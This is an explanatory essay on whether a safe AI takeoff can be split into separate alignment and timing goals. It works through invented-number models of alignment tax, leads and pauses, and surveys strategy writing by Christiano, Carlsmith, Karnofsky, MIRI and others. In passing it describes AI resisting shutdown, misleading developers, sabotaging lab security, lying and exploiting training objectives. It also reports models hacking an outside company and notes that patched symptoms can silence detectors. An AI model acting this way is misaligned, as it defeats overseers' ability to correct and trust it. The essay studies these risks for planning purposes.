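# Can the goal of a safe AI takeoff be split into separate goals for alignment and timing?

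## What a safe takeoff is, and what it means for its parts to be independent

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts in every field. It ends in superintelligence, which the philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines as AI that beats any human expert by a wide margin at basically every cognitive task where such a margin is possible, which excludes noughts and crosses. A takeoff is an intelligence explosion if AI systems drive it by speeding up AI research, with better systems doing more of the research that produces still better ones.

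The takeoff is safe if humans do not lose control and nobody uses the new systems for a disastrous concentration or misuse of power. Carlsmith describes loss of control as the extreme case of behaviours such as resisting shutdown, misleading developers about motives and abilities, or acquiring resources without permission. If enough systems behave like this and humans fail to correct them, the systems become the dominant actors on the planet, whether or not they worked together. He does not count power that humans hand over willingly as lost control, but he notes that it makes later misbehaviour more effective. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily.

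People can misuse power even when AI obeys them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence among the challenges ahead, along with new weapons and unsettled questions about the rights of digital beings. It argues against what it calls a common view, that the outcome depends entirely on whether AI is aligned and that aligned AI will solve the other problems.

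People who plan for a safe takeoff usually divide the work into alignment and governance. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, so that it does not seek power against them. Governance covers the rules, agreements and decisions that determine who builds advanced AI, how fast they build it, and who controls its use. Governance can fail even when alignment succeeds, for example if a would-be dictator controls a perfectly obedient system.

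Several quantities matter to both alignment and timing. The alignment tax is the extra time or computing power needed, or the performance lost, when a developer builds an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The leading project is the company or state programme with the most capable AI at a given moment, and its lead is how long it could stop before its nearest rival caught up. Pace is how fast capability rises during the takeoff. It is separate from the start date, since a takeoff could begin late and then run very fast. Hazard is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 2% a month gives about a 21.5% chance of catastrophe over a year.

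### The pace in late 2026

Developers have begun to publish their own measurements of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic measured no area in which Claude works with full autonomy. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

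METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, also gives an outside estimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

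Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the evaluators' wider range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, and their very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The benchmark index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Staff polls put individual speed-ups as high as twelve times, but the evaluators treated this as very weak evidence, since speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A real acceleration still seems likely, but its size is much less certain.

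Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had seen only the public version. If she is even roughly right, the people deciding how much alignment work to fund and the people deciding how fast to go are doing so in the same months, so it matters a good deal whether they need to talk to each other.

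### Three things that "the goal can be decomposed" may mean

The weakest claim is bookkeeping. Write A for "the AI systems that matter are aligned" and S for "the takeoff is safe". Then, as a matter of arithmetic,

P(S) = P(A) × P(S given A) + P(not A) × P(S given not A).

If no takeoff can be safe without alignment, the last term is zero and the formula shrinks to the one that people usually quote:

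P(S) = P(A) × P(S given A).

Strictly, the last term may not be zero. Carlsmith allows for a world that "handles" the problem, in which humans build superintelligent agents, never learn to use the agents' main abilities safely, and confine them to narrow tasks or very restrictive environments. Without that case, the short formula always holds, even if the success or failure of alignment completely determined whether governance succeeded. The same kind of formula works for asteroids. No takeoff can be safe if an asteroid destroys civilisation first, so the chance of a safe takeoff equals the chance that no asteroid does so times the chance of a safe takeoff given that none does. Formulas like these don't show how to organise the work.

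A stronger claim is that the parts are statistically independent, which means that learning how one went doesn't change your estimate of how the other went. G stands for "governance goes well", meaning that nobody concentrates or misuses power disastrously. If A and G are independent, the probability of getting both is P(A) × P(G).

Haste is the obvious reason for doubt. Alignment takes time, and a project in a hurry has less of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to suggest that haste harms governance too. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had been compressed into ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different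 and filled with far more risks". The problem is that technology speeds up while human thought, meetings and electoral calendars do not, as if everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is an illustration rather than data, and the paper does not claim that faster progress is worse overall, but it gives a plausible mechanism by which speed makes bad decisions more likely.

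In an example with invented numbers, the whole field is equally likely to move at a measured or a hasty pace, and haste lowers both chances.

| Pace | P(A) | P(G) | P(A and G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Hasty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Not yet known | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

If the pace is known, the two parts are independent, so the chance that both succeed is the product of their separate chances. That is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at the measured pace and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 at the other. For someone who does not know the pace, the parts are not independent: multiplying 0.6 by 0.7 gives 0.42, but the true chance that both succeed is 0.46. News that alignment had succeeded should raise this person's confidence in governance from 0.70 to about 0.77, because it is evidence of a measured pace, while news of failure should lower it to 0.60. The bookkeeping formula still holds, since 0.6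 × 0.767 is about 0.46. The dependence disappears once the pace is known, but the pace is one of the things governance is supposed to decide.

The third claim is independence of choice, which means that the best action on one part does not depend on the state of the other. This is the claim that matters for planning, because planners choose their actions but can only influence probabilities. Statistical independence is a poor guide to independence of choice, because either can hold without the other. For example, the harvests of two neighbouring farms rise and fall together with the rain, but each farmer can sow without asking the other. A household with savings for only one repair has to consider its roof and its car together, even though they break down for unrelated reasons.

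The table above is consistent with independence of choice. If haste lowers both chances and slowing down has no downside, slower is better whatever the state of alignment research. Independence of choice fails once slowing down has one. Suppose the leading project can go ahead now or pause alone for a year. The pause gives its researchers time but lets a less scrupulous rival close in, which cuts the chance that an aligned takeoff ends safely from 0.9 to 0.7. The entries below show the chance of a safe takeoff, again with invented numbers.

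| State of alignment research | Go ahead now | Pause alone for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Immature | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Mature | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 | 0.97 × 0.7 = 0.68 |

The project should pause if the research is immature and go ahead if it is mature. The bookkeeping formula produced all four entries, but nothing in it indicated that the right choice would reverse. A timing team that never consulted the alignment researchers would choose correctly in one row and make a serious mistake in the other.

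We can test any proposed link between the parts by asking whether the best choice about one would change if the other were in a different state. Some real decisions already look like this. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, so a safety failure changed a decision about timing. The incident also moved staff to safety work. OpenAI says that documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, with growth picking up after its response to the break-in. This shows only that a developer acted as though the choices were linked, not that it chose well.

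The two parts are more tightly linked when one action affects both. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that such a system could also be an automated alignment researcher. Deciding how quickly to build it would therefore affect both pace and alignment.

Anthropic's redactions are a less obvious case. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make the outside assessment harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. The commercial motive is a reason for some suspicion. But if he is right about the roadmap, publishing the evidence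 would both improve public oversight and speed up AI development. Whether that would be worthwhile depends partly on how well alignment work could keep up.

### Complements and substitutes

Two efforts are complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable. Alignment and governance look like complements in the short formula, because aligning a system is worth less if a tyrant will probably seize it. Raising P(A) by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the chance of a safe takeoff if an aligned takeoff has a 90% chance of ending safely, but only 0.05 if that chance is 50%.

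Complements do not always have to be planned together. If alignment work does not affect governance, governance work does not affect alignment, and the two draw on separate funds, then each team should make its own factor as large as it can and need not know the other's. The interaction matters when effort has an alternative use. Suppose the same researchers could add 0.07 to the chance of a safe takeoff in some other way. Alignment work is the better use of their time if it adds 0.09 but not if it adds 0.05. The amount it adds depends on the state of governance, so the right use of the researchers does too.

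In some cases, work on alignment and work on timing also look like substitutes. If humanity could agree never to build superintelligence, and could enforce the agreement, there would be little need to align it. A method that made alignment very easy would remove one of the main reasons for slowing down, though someone could still misuse an obedient system.

The same two efforts can be substitutes or complements, depending on the size of the gap they need to close. Suppose that an aligned system takes six months longer to build than an unaligned one and that the leading project is three months ahead. Research that cuts the extra build time by three months closes the gap, and so does an agreement that lengthens the lead by three months. Once either is in place, the other adds nothing on this count, so they are substitutes. If the aligned system instead takes nine months longer, closing the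 gap requires both efforts, so they are complements. Carlsmith makes a related point when he says that the alignment tax has to be low enough only for the competition that actually exists. A funder with money for one of the two efforts would therefore benefit from finding out the size of the gap first. Either effort is enough to close a three-month gap, but if the gap is six months, the money is wasted unless somebody else pays for the other effort.

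## How the goal has been divided

Planners have divided the goal in several ways, and hardly any claim that the parts are independent. Most say that progress on one part changes how much progress the others need. They disagree about how strong this effect is, and about whether one part is so hard, or so easy, that it should determine the whole plan.

### Parts that can partly replace each other

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew an influential map of the field for a 2019 talk and shared it in a post, *AI alignment landscape*. The map divides the goal of "making AI go well" into making AI aligned, making it competent and coping with its impacts. He splits alignment into two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Researchers can reduce the tax, either by making easily aligned methods more powerful or by aligning methods that are already powerful. Or developers can pay it, because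 they take the risk seriously or because an agreement obliges them to.

A diagram like this doesn't show how the branches affect each other. Christiano's earlier essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, argues that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other. He compares safe systems with the best available ones by efficiency. A safe system with 10% efficiency costs ten times as much for the same task. If safe systems were fully efficient, using them would require no sacrifice, and the most serious danger would be gone however badly society coordinated. He estimates that if unsafe systems were ten times as productive, the resources behind them could multiply their share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a little cheating would soon matter.

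Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but probably can't handle a tenfold one. He therefore prefers research that would raise safe systems from 10% efficiency to 90% over research that would raise them from 1% to 10%. This preference depends on how well society coordinates.

| Chance that society copes if safe systems have an efficiency of | 1% | 10% | 90% |
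|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Strong institutions | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

With weak institutions, going from 1% to 10% adds 0.04 and going from 10% to 90% adds 0.55. With strong institutions, the first improvement adds 0.50 and the second adds 0.15, so the better research target depends on how strong institutions are.

The expected speed of takeoff can also affect which alignment research to prioritize. Christiano considers a takeoff so fast that the first developer could take over the world before anyone caught up. A safe AI that was ten times less efficient might then need ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a rival was close behind. By his reasoning, researchers who expect this should care more about bringing very inefficient safe methods up to 10% efficiency. He thinks such a takeoff is unlikely.

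There is still a good case for letting alignment researchers focus on alignment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose views are close to Christiano's, points out that they can study how to make one system try to do what one person wants without having to predict what governments will do. This argument for dividing the work holds even if the parts of the problem interact. Researchers who leave diplomacy to others may still need to know roughly how large an alignment tax developers will accept.

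A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum divides the goal into three "pillars". The first is technical alignment research. The other two are social, and cover cautious deployment decisions and coordination between the organisations that could deploy very powerful AI. The model assumes that deploying an unaligned AI this powerful would almost certainly kill everyone. Success requires a total of 100 points across the pillars, which could be split 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5. If the model had no other conditions, the pillars would be perfect substitutes, and a funder could buy whichever points cost least.

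However, the post says each pillar generally needs a minimum number of points. Even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it. The post gives no figure for the minimum, though its 90-5-5 example implies that five points can be enough. Progress on one pillar can also produce progress on another. Suppose researchers gained 60 points by learning to read an AI's mind reliably. Developers could then see whether a system was aligned, which might add another 60 points on deployment decisions for little extra effort.

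The post also says the scores will probably rise and fall together, because a more competent world would do better on all three. That link is only statistical, but one of the post's imagined cases has a more direct one. A company has almost finished an aligned system when it hears, wrongly, that a competitor is about to deploy its own. The company trusts its own system more than the competitor's, so it deploys early, and the system turns out to be unaligned. Better information about the competitor might have given the alignment team the time it needed.

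A reply to the post adds that the deadline for reaching 100 points can move. Weaker AI systems might help with alignment research or make a takeover harder, which would delay when a complete solution is needed. They might also do damage that leaves people less able to respond. Timing therefore affects both how much progress people make and when they need to make it.

### Difficulty and competence

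Carlsmith separates what people can change from what they can't. His "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which training methods produce AIs that scheme against their developers, or how much performance an AI loses if its reasoning has to stay readable. Nature sets these facts, though people are uncertain about them. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid losing control. The chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over the possible problem profiles:

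P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure given that profile).

The best use of human effort depends on the problem profile, even though nobody can change that profile. Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, and that a funder can pay for alignment research or for work on restraining AI development. Research raises the chance of avoiding failure by 0.05 if alignment is easy and by 0.10 if it is hard. Restraint adds nothing if alignment is easy but 0.30 if it is hard. If h is the probability that alignment is hard, research adds 0.05 + 0.05h on average and restraint adds 0.3h. With these invented numbers, restraint is the better choice when h is above 20%.

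Carlsmith divides competence into three "security factors". Safety progress raises the limit on how powerful a system a developer can build safely. Risk evaluation measures how powerful the developer's systems are and how close they are to that limit. Capability restraint stops the developer from going past it. He compares the task to exploring a dark cave in which some surfaces are covered with toxic slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it with, and the self-control to stand still until it has melted. Likewise, restraint is of limited use to a developer that can't evaluate risk, and better safety progress reduces the need for restraint.

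How much of each factor people need depends on their goal. Carlsmith uses "victory" to mean that humans avoid losing control and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" to mean that they keep control but give up some of those benefits. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be a costly non-failure, achieved mostly through restraint.

Carlsmith would accept costly non-failure if necessary, but he doubts that it would always last, because some of the benefits people would give up are useful for safety, such as superintelligent help with governance or with aligning the next generation of systems. His definition of "victory" also leaves out much of what governance is for. It requires only that some humans could use superintelligence well, so a totalitarian regime that used it badly could still meet the definition.

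### Work that helps whatever else happens

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, comes closest to claiming that the parts are independent. He prefers a "playbook", a collection of moves that can each improve the odds, to a plan, which suggests that several things must all go right. The four moves are alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. He favours them because some success at any one of them can help, and more success helps more, even if people badly neglect the others. He sets no minimum for any of them, and he thinks most people can reasonably choose among them by personal fit.

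Karnofsky claims that each of the four moves helps however far the others have advanced, but a move can help without being the best one to make. A smoke alarm is useful in any house, for example, but it is a better purchase for a house that doesn't have one. To choose a move without considering progress on the others, the ranking of the four would have to stay the same whatever that progress was, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it does.

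His reasons for the moves often depend on how they affect one another. If a standard kept companies from deploying systems without good evidence of alignment, a method that provided the evidence would be worth a lot of money. A convincing demonstration that an AI was deceiving its developers would strengthen the case for standards. A careful company with a lead of several months could use early AI systems to do a lot of alignment research, and good security might help it keep that lead by slowing theft.

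Carl Shulman, a researcher whose comment Karnofsky quotes, explains why standards alone may not gain much time. If effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows fourfold every year, a developer that ignores the rules and has one-sixteenth of the resources will catch up in two years, because 4 × 4 = 16. Reducing its share to 1/256 would add only two more years. Shulman thinks that even three to twelve extra months could be valuable because researchers might get alignment to work in that time, so the value of a delay depends on what they can do with it.

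One reader objected that two of the moves may conflict, because more effort on careful companies could make standards harder to get. A careful company has to attract investors and staff, so it is likely to resist any rule that would slow it down substantially. By competing, it also pushes other companies to go faster. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. Karnofsky, who disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president, thought the effect on regulation was far from obvious. A rule that applies to every company needn't put any one of them at a disadvantage, and large firms in other industries have supported regulation that slowed them down. The objection is still a reasonable one.

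Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised a different problem. If developers align systems of roughly human ability, those systems may speed up capability research more than they speed up the thinking needed to keep the next systems safe. That thinking includes new alignment research and better ways for humans and AIs to coordinate. More generally, Dai worries that AI will create opportunities for serious mistakes faster than people acquire the wisdom to avoid them. He suggests research on making AI better at philosophy.

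Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern and said he had concentrated on misalignment because his readers did. Another commenter doubted that a lack of philosophy was the problem. He thought people fight because they believe they are competing for limited resources, and that increasing the total would help. Dai answered that Russia and Ukraine both have plenty of natural resources and low birth rates, yet they are at war.

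Dai's worry about pace depends only on AI helping some kinds of research more than others, not on who is right about war. Capability research may benefit more because its results are easier to check, though how much more is an empirical question. If the difference is large, aligning the first powerful systems will speed up the next stage and so increase the need for restraint, even though success on alignment usually looks like a reason to worry less about pace.

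### Stopping first, or expecting alignment to be cheap

Some people think one part of the goal should come before the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it thinks researchers cannot solve alignment in the time available. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated its view that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI (2024) had already made an international halt its first priority. It kept some alignment research going, but had become more pessimistic that this research would produce results in time if policy failed. MIRI thus treats the two efforts as strong complements, since alignment research is worth little without the time that a halt would provide.

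*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of halt that MIRI's governance team has in mind. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is strict, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as much. The coalition would also restrict research on algorithms, since better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems within the limit.

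Scher and colleagues think alignment could take decades, so the halt would have to be global. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

The paper's evidence that alignment is not on track comes mostly from current systems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models lie and exploit flaws in their training objectives despite their developers' efforts. The paper argues that if developers can't solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones in time, when a mistake may be irreversible. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence of how fast the methods will improve. The conclusion depends on both, and the paper does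 not claim to defend it fully.

The paper's second argument, which needs less pessimism, is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from other technologies. That is a strong reason to reduce the risk, but showing that a halt is the right way to do it requires comparing the dangers of a halt with those of the alternatives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the same team, roughly compares four scenarios. It rates a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and as medium-risk for locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime. It rates a race led by the American government as high-risk for everything except misuse. The team favours a halt, and its ratings are judgments without probabilities. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) repeated in June that the other scenarios all carried an unacceptable risk.

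Even so, the team lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. The halt should last until researchers have good reason to believe that development can resume without catastrophic risk, so somebody still has to solve alignment, or give up superintelligence for good. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leadership would next turn to enhanced human labour, for example from people with improved cognitive abilities or from detailed computer emulations of human brains. MIRI therefore puts the halt first but makes its end depend on progress in alignment.

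At the other extreme, alignment might put developers at so little disadvantage that little coordination is needed. Christiano agrees that coordination would not be essential if safe AI were fully efficient. Shah comes closest to predicting that things will turn out roughly this way. In his 2020 newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he summarised conversations with four researchers, including himself and Christiano, who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". They thought sudden jumps in capability were unlikely, and they expected ordinary machine learning researchers to try to fix problems as evidence of them built up.

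If they are right, international agreements need to accomplish less, but coordination may still be necessary. Christiano, one of the four, thought both technical and social progress were needed. OpenAI moved staff to safety work after its models hacked Hugging Face, which fits the prediction that developers respond to evidence. But the evidence in that case was a real break-in, and faster AI research leaves less time to respond to the next problem.

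Companies' self-interest gives the optimists some support. A commenter on Karnofsky's playbook pointed out that Uber's self-driving division never recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and that Uber sold the division in 2020. AI companies therefore have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. The same commenter still wanted regulation, because a company can profit from an unsafe product if other people bear the cost. Commercial pressure also works only if customers notice the failure and the world survives it, so it is weakest against an AI that hides its aims until it can take control.

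Some positions fall in between. Reed (2026) summarises an interview recorded in June with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, who says that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. The interview also covers whether governments should slow development while researchers find out which methods they can trust. For someone with this view, the case for slowing down depends partly on how quickly such evidence could appear.

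Much of the disagreement between MIRI and the optimists is about Carlsmith's problem profile. MIRI thinks alignment is very likely to be hard, and the optimists think this is much less likely. In the example with restraint and research, that difference alone could lead two funders with the same goal to fund different things.

| Division | Parts | Interactions claimed | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|
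| Christiano's reduce-or-pay split | 2 | Strength on one side can offset weakness on the other, and a larger efficiency gap makes coordination harder | Some progress on both sides, unless safe AI is fully efficient |
| The three pillars | 3 | The pillars partly replace each other, and progress on one can make another easier | A small amount on each, with no figure given |
| Carlsmith's problem and competence profiles | 2, with competence divided into 3 factors | The best response depends on how hard alignment is | To build superintelligence safely, enough safety progress to cover it, and enough restraint and risk evaluation until then |
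| Karnofsky's playbook | 4 | Each move can help if people neglect the others, but several strengthen each other | None |
| MIRI's halt-first position | 2, in order | Alignment research needs the time that a halt provides, and ending the halt safely depends on its results | A global halt, then justified confidence in safety before development resumes |

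## How the cost of alignment uses up a lead

When the leading project takes on the cost of alignment, it loses some of its lead. How much it loses depends on the form the cost takes.

### Delays, running costs and weaker systems

In the simplest case, alignment work delays the leading project once. For example, if researchers find a fault in the project's system and spend four months redesigning the training process before carrying on at full speed, a six-month lead shrinks to two months, however much work is left.

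A project might instead spend part of its computing power or staff time on safety for as long as development lasts. In the economic model that *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises, developers divide their spending between safety and performance, so more of one means less of the other. Suppose that progress is proportional to the resources left for it. A project that spends a share s on safety then needs T/(1 − s) months for work that would otherwise take T months, so its delay is

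T × s/(1 − s).

If a project devotes 20% of its resources to alignment, work that would have taken two years takes 30 months, which uses up a six-month lead, while work that would have taken six months is delayed by only six weeks. A project with a three-month lead could devote that share to alignment without losing its lead only if it was within a year of finishing. The real delay may be smaller, because doubling the resources for research rarely doubles its speed. It could be larger in an intelligence explosion, where slower progress leaves the project with weaker AI researchers for the next step.

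An aligned system might also be ready on time but perform worse, a loss that can be roughly converted into time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If alignment lowers a system's score by 7 points, it loses about six months of progress, and a leader three months ahead will be behind when it finishes. Unlike a delay, this loss lasts for as long as unaligned systems compete with aligned ones. Christiano's tenfold efficiency gap was a loss of this kind.

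*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) shows the different forms on one graph by plotting the safety work a technology needs against how capable the technology is. Some problems have clean solutions, so the curve flattens once somebody finds one. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also work in much larger buildings. In computer security, the curve keeps climbing because new infrastructure gives attackers new openings. Many problems combine both patterns. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them still slightly reduces efficiency.

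He measures the safety tax as the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. He expects it to rise to a peak and then settle at a long-run level once the research is done. His best guess is that the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and the long-run level. A peak tax of 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay, while a peak of a thousand times capability spending would need very serious coordination.

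A sudden peak in the safety work required can stall a project's other progress. If one training run produces a large jump in capability, a project that was devoting a tenth of its resources to safety may have to devote nearly all of them to it for a while. Twenty months at 10% would set the project back two months, and four months at 100% would set it back another four. A leader that planned only for the ordinary rate could lose its lead at the peak. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, but he has no measurements of the resources safety requires, so how that requirement changes as capability grows is conjecture.

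### When a careful leader finishes first

Suppose the only cost is a one-off delay D, and the leader has a lead L over a rival that skips alignment. If the leader could finish an unaligned system at time T, it will finish an aligned one at T + D, and the rival will finish at T + L. The careful leader finishes first only if

D ≤ L.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a version of this condition from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. The condition assumes that finishing first is enough, for example because the leader can then protect the world from the rival's system. That is a strong assumption, especially if aligned systems stay weaker than unaligned ones.

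Nobody knows D in advance. As an illustration, let it follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which means that alignment work has the same chance of succeeding each month however long it has already taken. The chance that the leader aligns its system before the rival catches up is then

P(success) = 1 − exp(−L/m).

| Starting point | No change | Lead doubled | Mean delay halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
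| Lead 3 months, mean delay 12 months | 22% | 39% | 39% | 63% |
| Lead 12 months, mean delay 12 months | 63% | 86% | 86% | 98% |

With a three-month lead, either improvement alone adds 17 percentage points to the chance of success, but the two together add 41, more than the sum, so the efforts are complements. With a twelve-month lead, each alone adds 23 points and the two together add only 35, so they are substitutes. For doubling the lead and halving the mean delay, the efforts change from complements to substitutes when the initial chance of success is about 38%. With a mean delay of twelve months, that corresponds to a lead of 5.8 months.

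This formula depends only on the ratio L/m, so a 10% longer lead always helps about as much as a 10% shorter delay. But governments and companies gain or lose time in months. If the mean delay is twelve months, adding one month to a three-month lead helps as much as cutting the delay to nine months. Adding one month to a twelve-month lead helps only as much as cutting the delay to about eleven.

The exponential distribution favors a project with a short lead because it allows for very quick success. Suppose instead that alignment takes at least six months, plus an uncertain period that averages another six. The mean is still twelve months, but a three-month lead gives no chance of success. Doubling the lead to six months leaves the chance at zero, and so does halving both parts of the delay. Making both changes raises it to 63%.

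### What might cause a long delay

In July 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a team that could get its AI to improve itself recursively within a year if the team ignored the consequences. He listed seventeen things that might make the team stop to redesign, rewrite or retrain large parts of the system.

In one scenario, the team wants an alarm for certain kinds of thought, but the system's thoughts are too opaque for anyone to build one. In another, the team stops the system from thinking about ways to deceive people, which also stops it from asking its programmers clarifying questions. The system might be so easy to trick that hardening it takes many months. Or the team might discover that its plan for using the system is unsafe and have to retrain the system for a different one.

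Soares gives no probabilities, but a simple example shows how the delays can add up. If each of the seventeen problems has a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the rest, and adds four months, the chance of at least one is 83% and the average delay is 6.8 months. The problems are unlikely to be independent, though, because an opaque system would make many of them more likely at once. In the extreme case where either all of them occur or none do, the average is the same, but there is a 90% chance of no delay and a 10% chance of a 68-month delay. A project with a three-month lead would succeed 17% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so an estimate of the average delay isn't enough to plan with.

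A hurried team may also think it has finished when it hasn't. Soares points out that removing the symptoms of a software problem is usually much easier than fixing the cause. If a team keeps removing symptoms, its detectors will eventually stop going off even though the system is still dangerous. A shorter lead makes the quick repair more tempting. The condition D ≤ L leaves out this risk because it assumes the team can tell when alignment work is finished.

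The list is better evidence that many things could go wrong than of how long they would take to fix. Soares later warned that it was a narrow sample, written by one person on one day. Some of it is dated. He worried that a system might understand people too poorly to ask them useful questions, but today's models do this easily. He also thinks the real difficulty comes earlier than anything on the list. A team might catch glimpses of its system planning to kill everyone and have no idea how to change it, so even a long lead could run out. An introductory note to the list calls for a careful developer with more than a year of lead and enough security to keep it.

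### Why the source of a lead matters

It matters in practice who sped up or slowed down to create a lead, even though the formula gives every six-month lead the same value. Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and stop there until its system is aligned, while its rival will reach that level in 27 months.

| Change | Leader reaches the level | Rival reaches the level | Lead |
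|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |
| Rival slows by 3 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up by 3 months | Month 21 | Month 27 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up by 3 months and rival responds by speeding up by 2 | Month 21 | Month 25 | 4 months |

Slowing the rival postpones the date by which alignment has to work. If the leader speeds up and the rival doesn't react, that date stays at month 27, but researchers get three more months with systems close to the dangerous level. Those months can be more useful than earlier ones, because researchers can test their methods on the kind of system they need to align. If the rival does react, the lead grows by one month, but everyone loses two months of total time. Speeding up is also harmful if the leader doesn't stop at the dangerous level, because it then reaches that level sooner.

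The lead that matters is the one a company has when AI reaches the dangerous level, and today's lead only roughly predicts it. A company that is ahead because it has more chips may stay ahead for years, while one that is ahead because of a new training method could lose its lead when the method leaks. Anyone who sets out to increase the lead therefore needs to say how they will do it and what the leader will do with the extra time.

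### What political will can buy

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time different amounts of political will could provide. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The last column below applies the exponential formula to his figures, with an invented mean delay of twelve months.

| Plan | Source of the time | Time for safety work | Success in the example |
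|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Over 99% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 63% to 95% |
| C | The leading company's own lead | 2 to 9 months | 15% to 53% |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | Almost none | Close to 0% |

The ten years in Plan A are not strictly a lead, because the main developers would all be slowing down together. In Plan C, the company aims for a quick and perhaps untidy handover, in which humans let AI systems run further AI development and its safety work. In Plan D, a few people with limited computing power try to get useful research out of the AI and prepare for a handover that might be safe. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making an effort, and the priority is to create political will.

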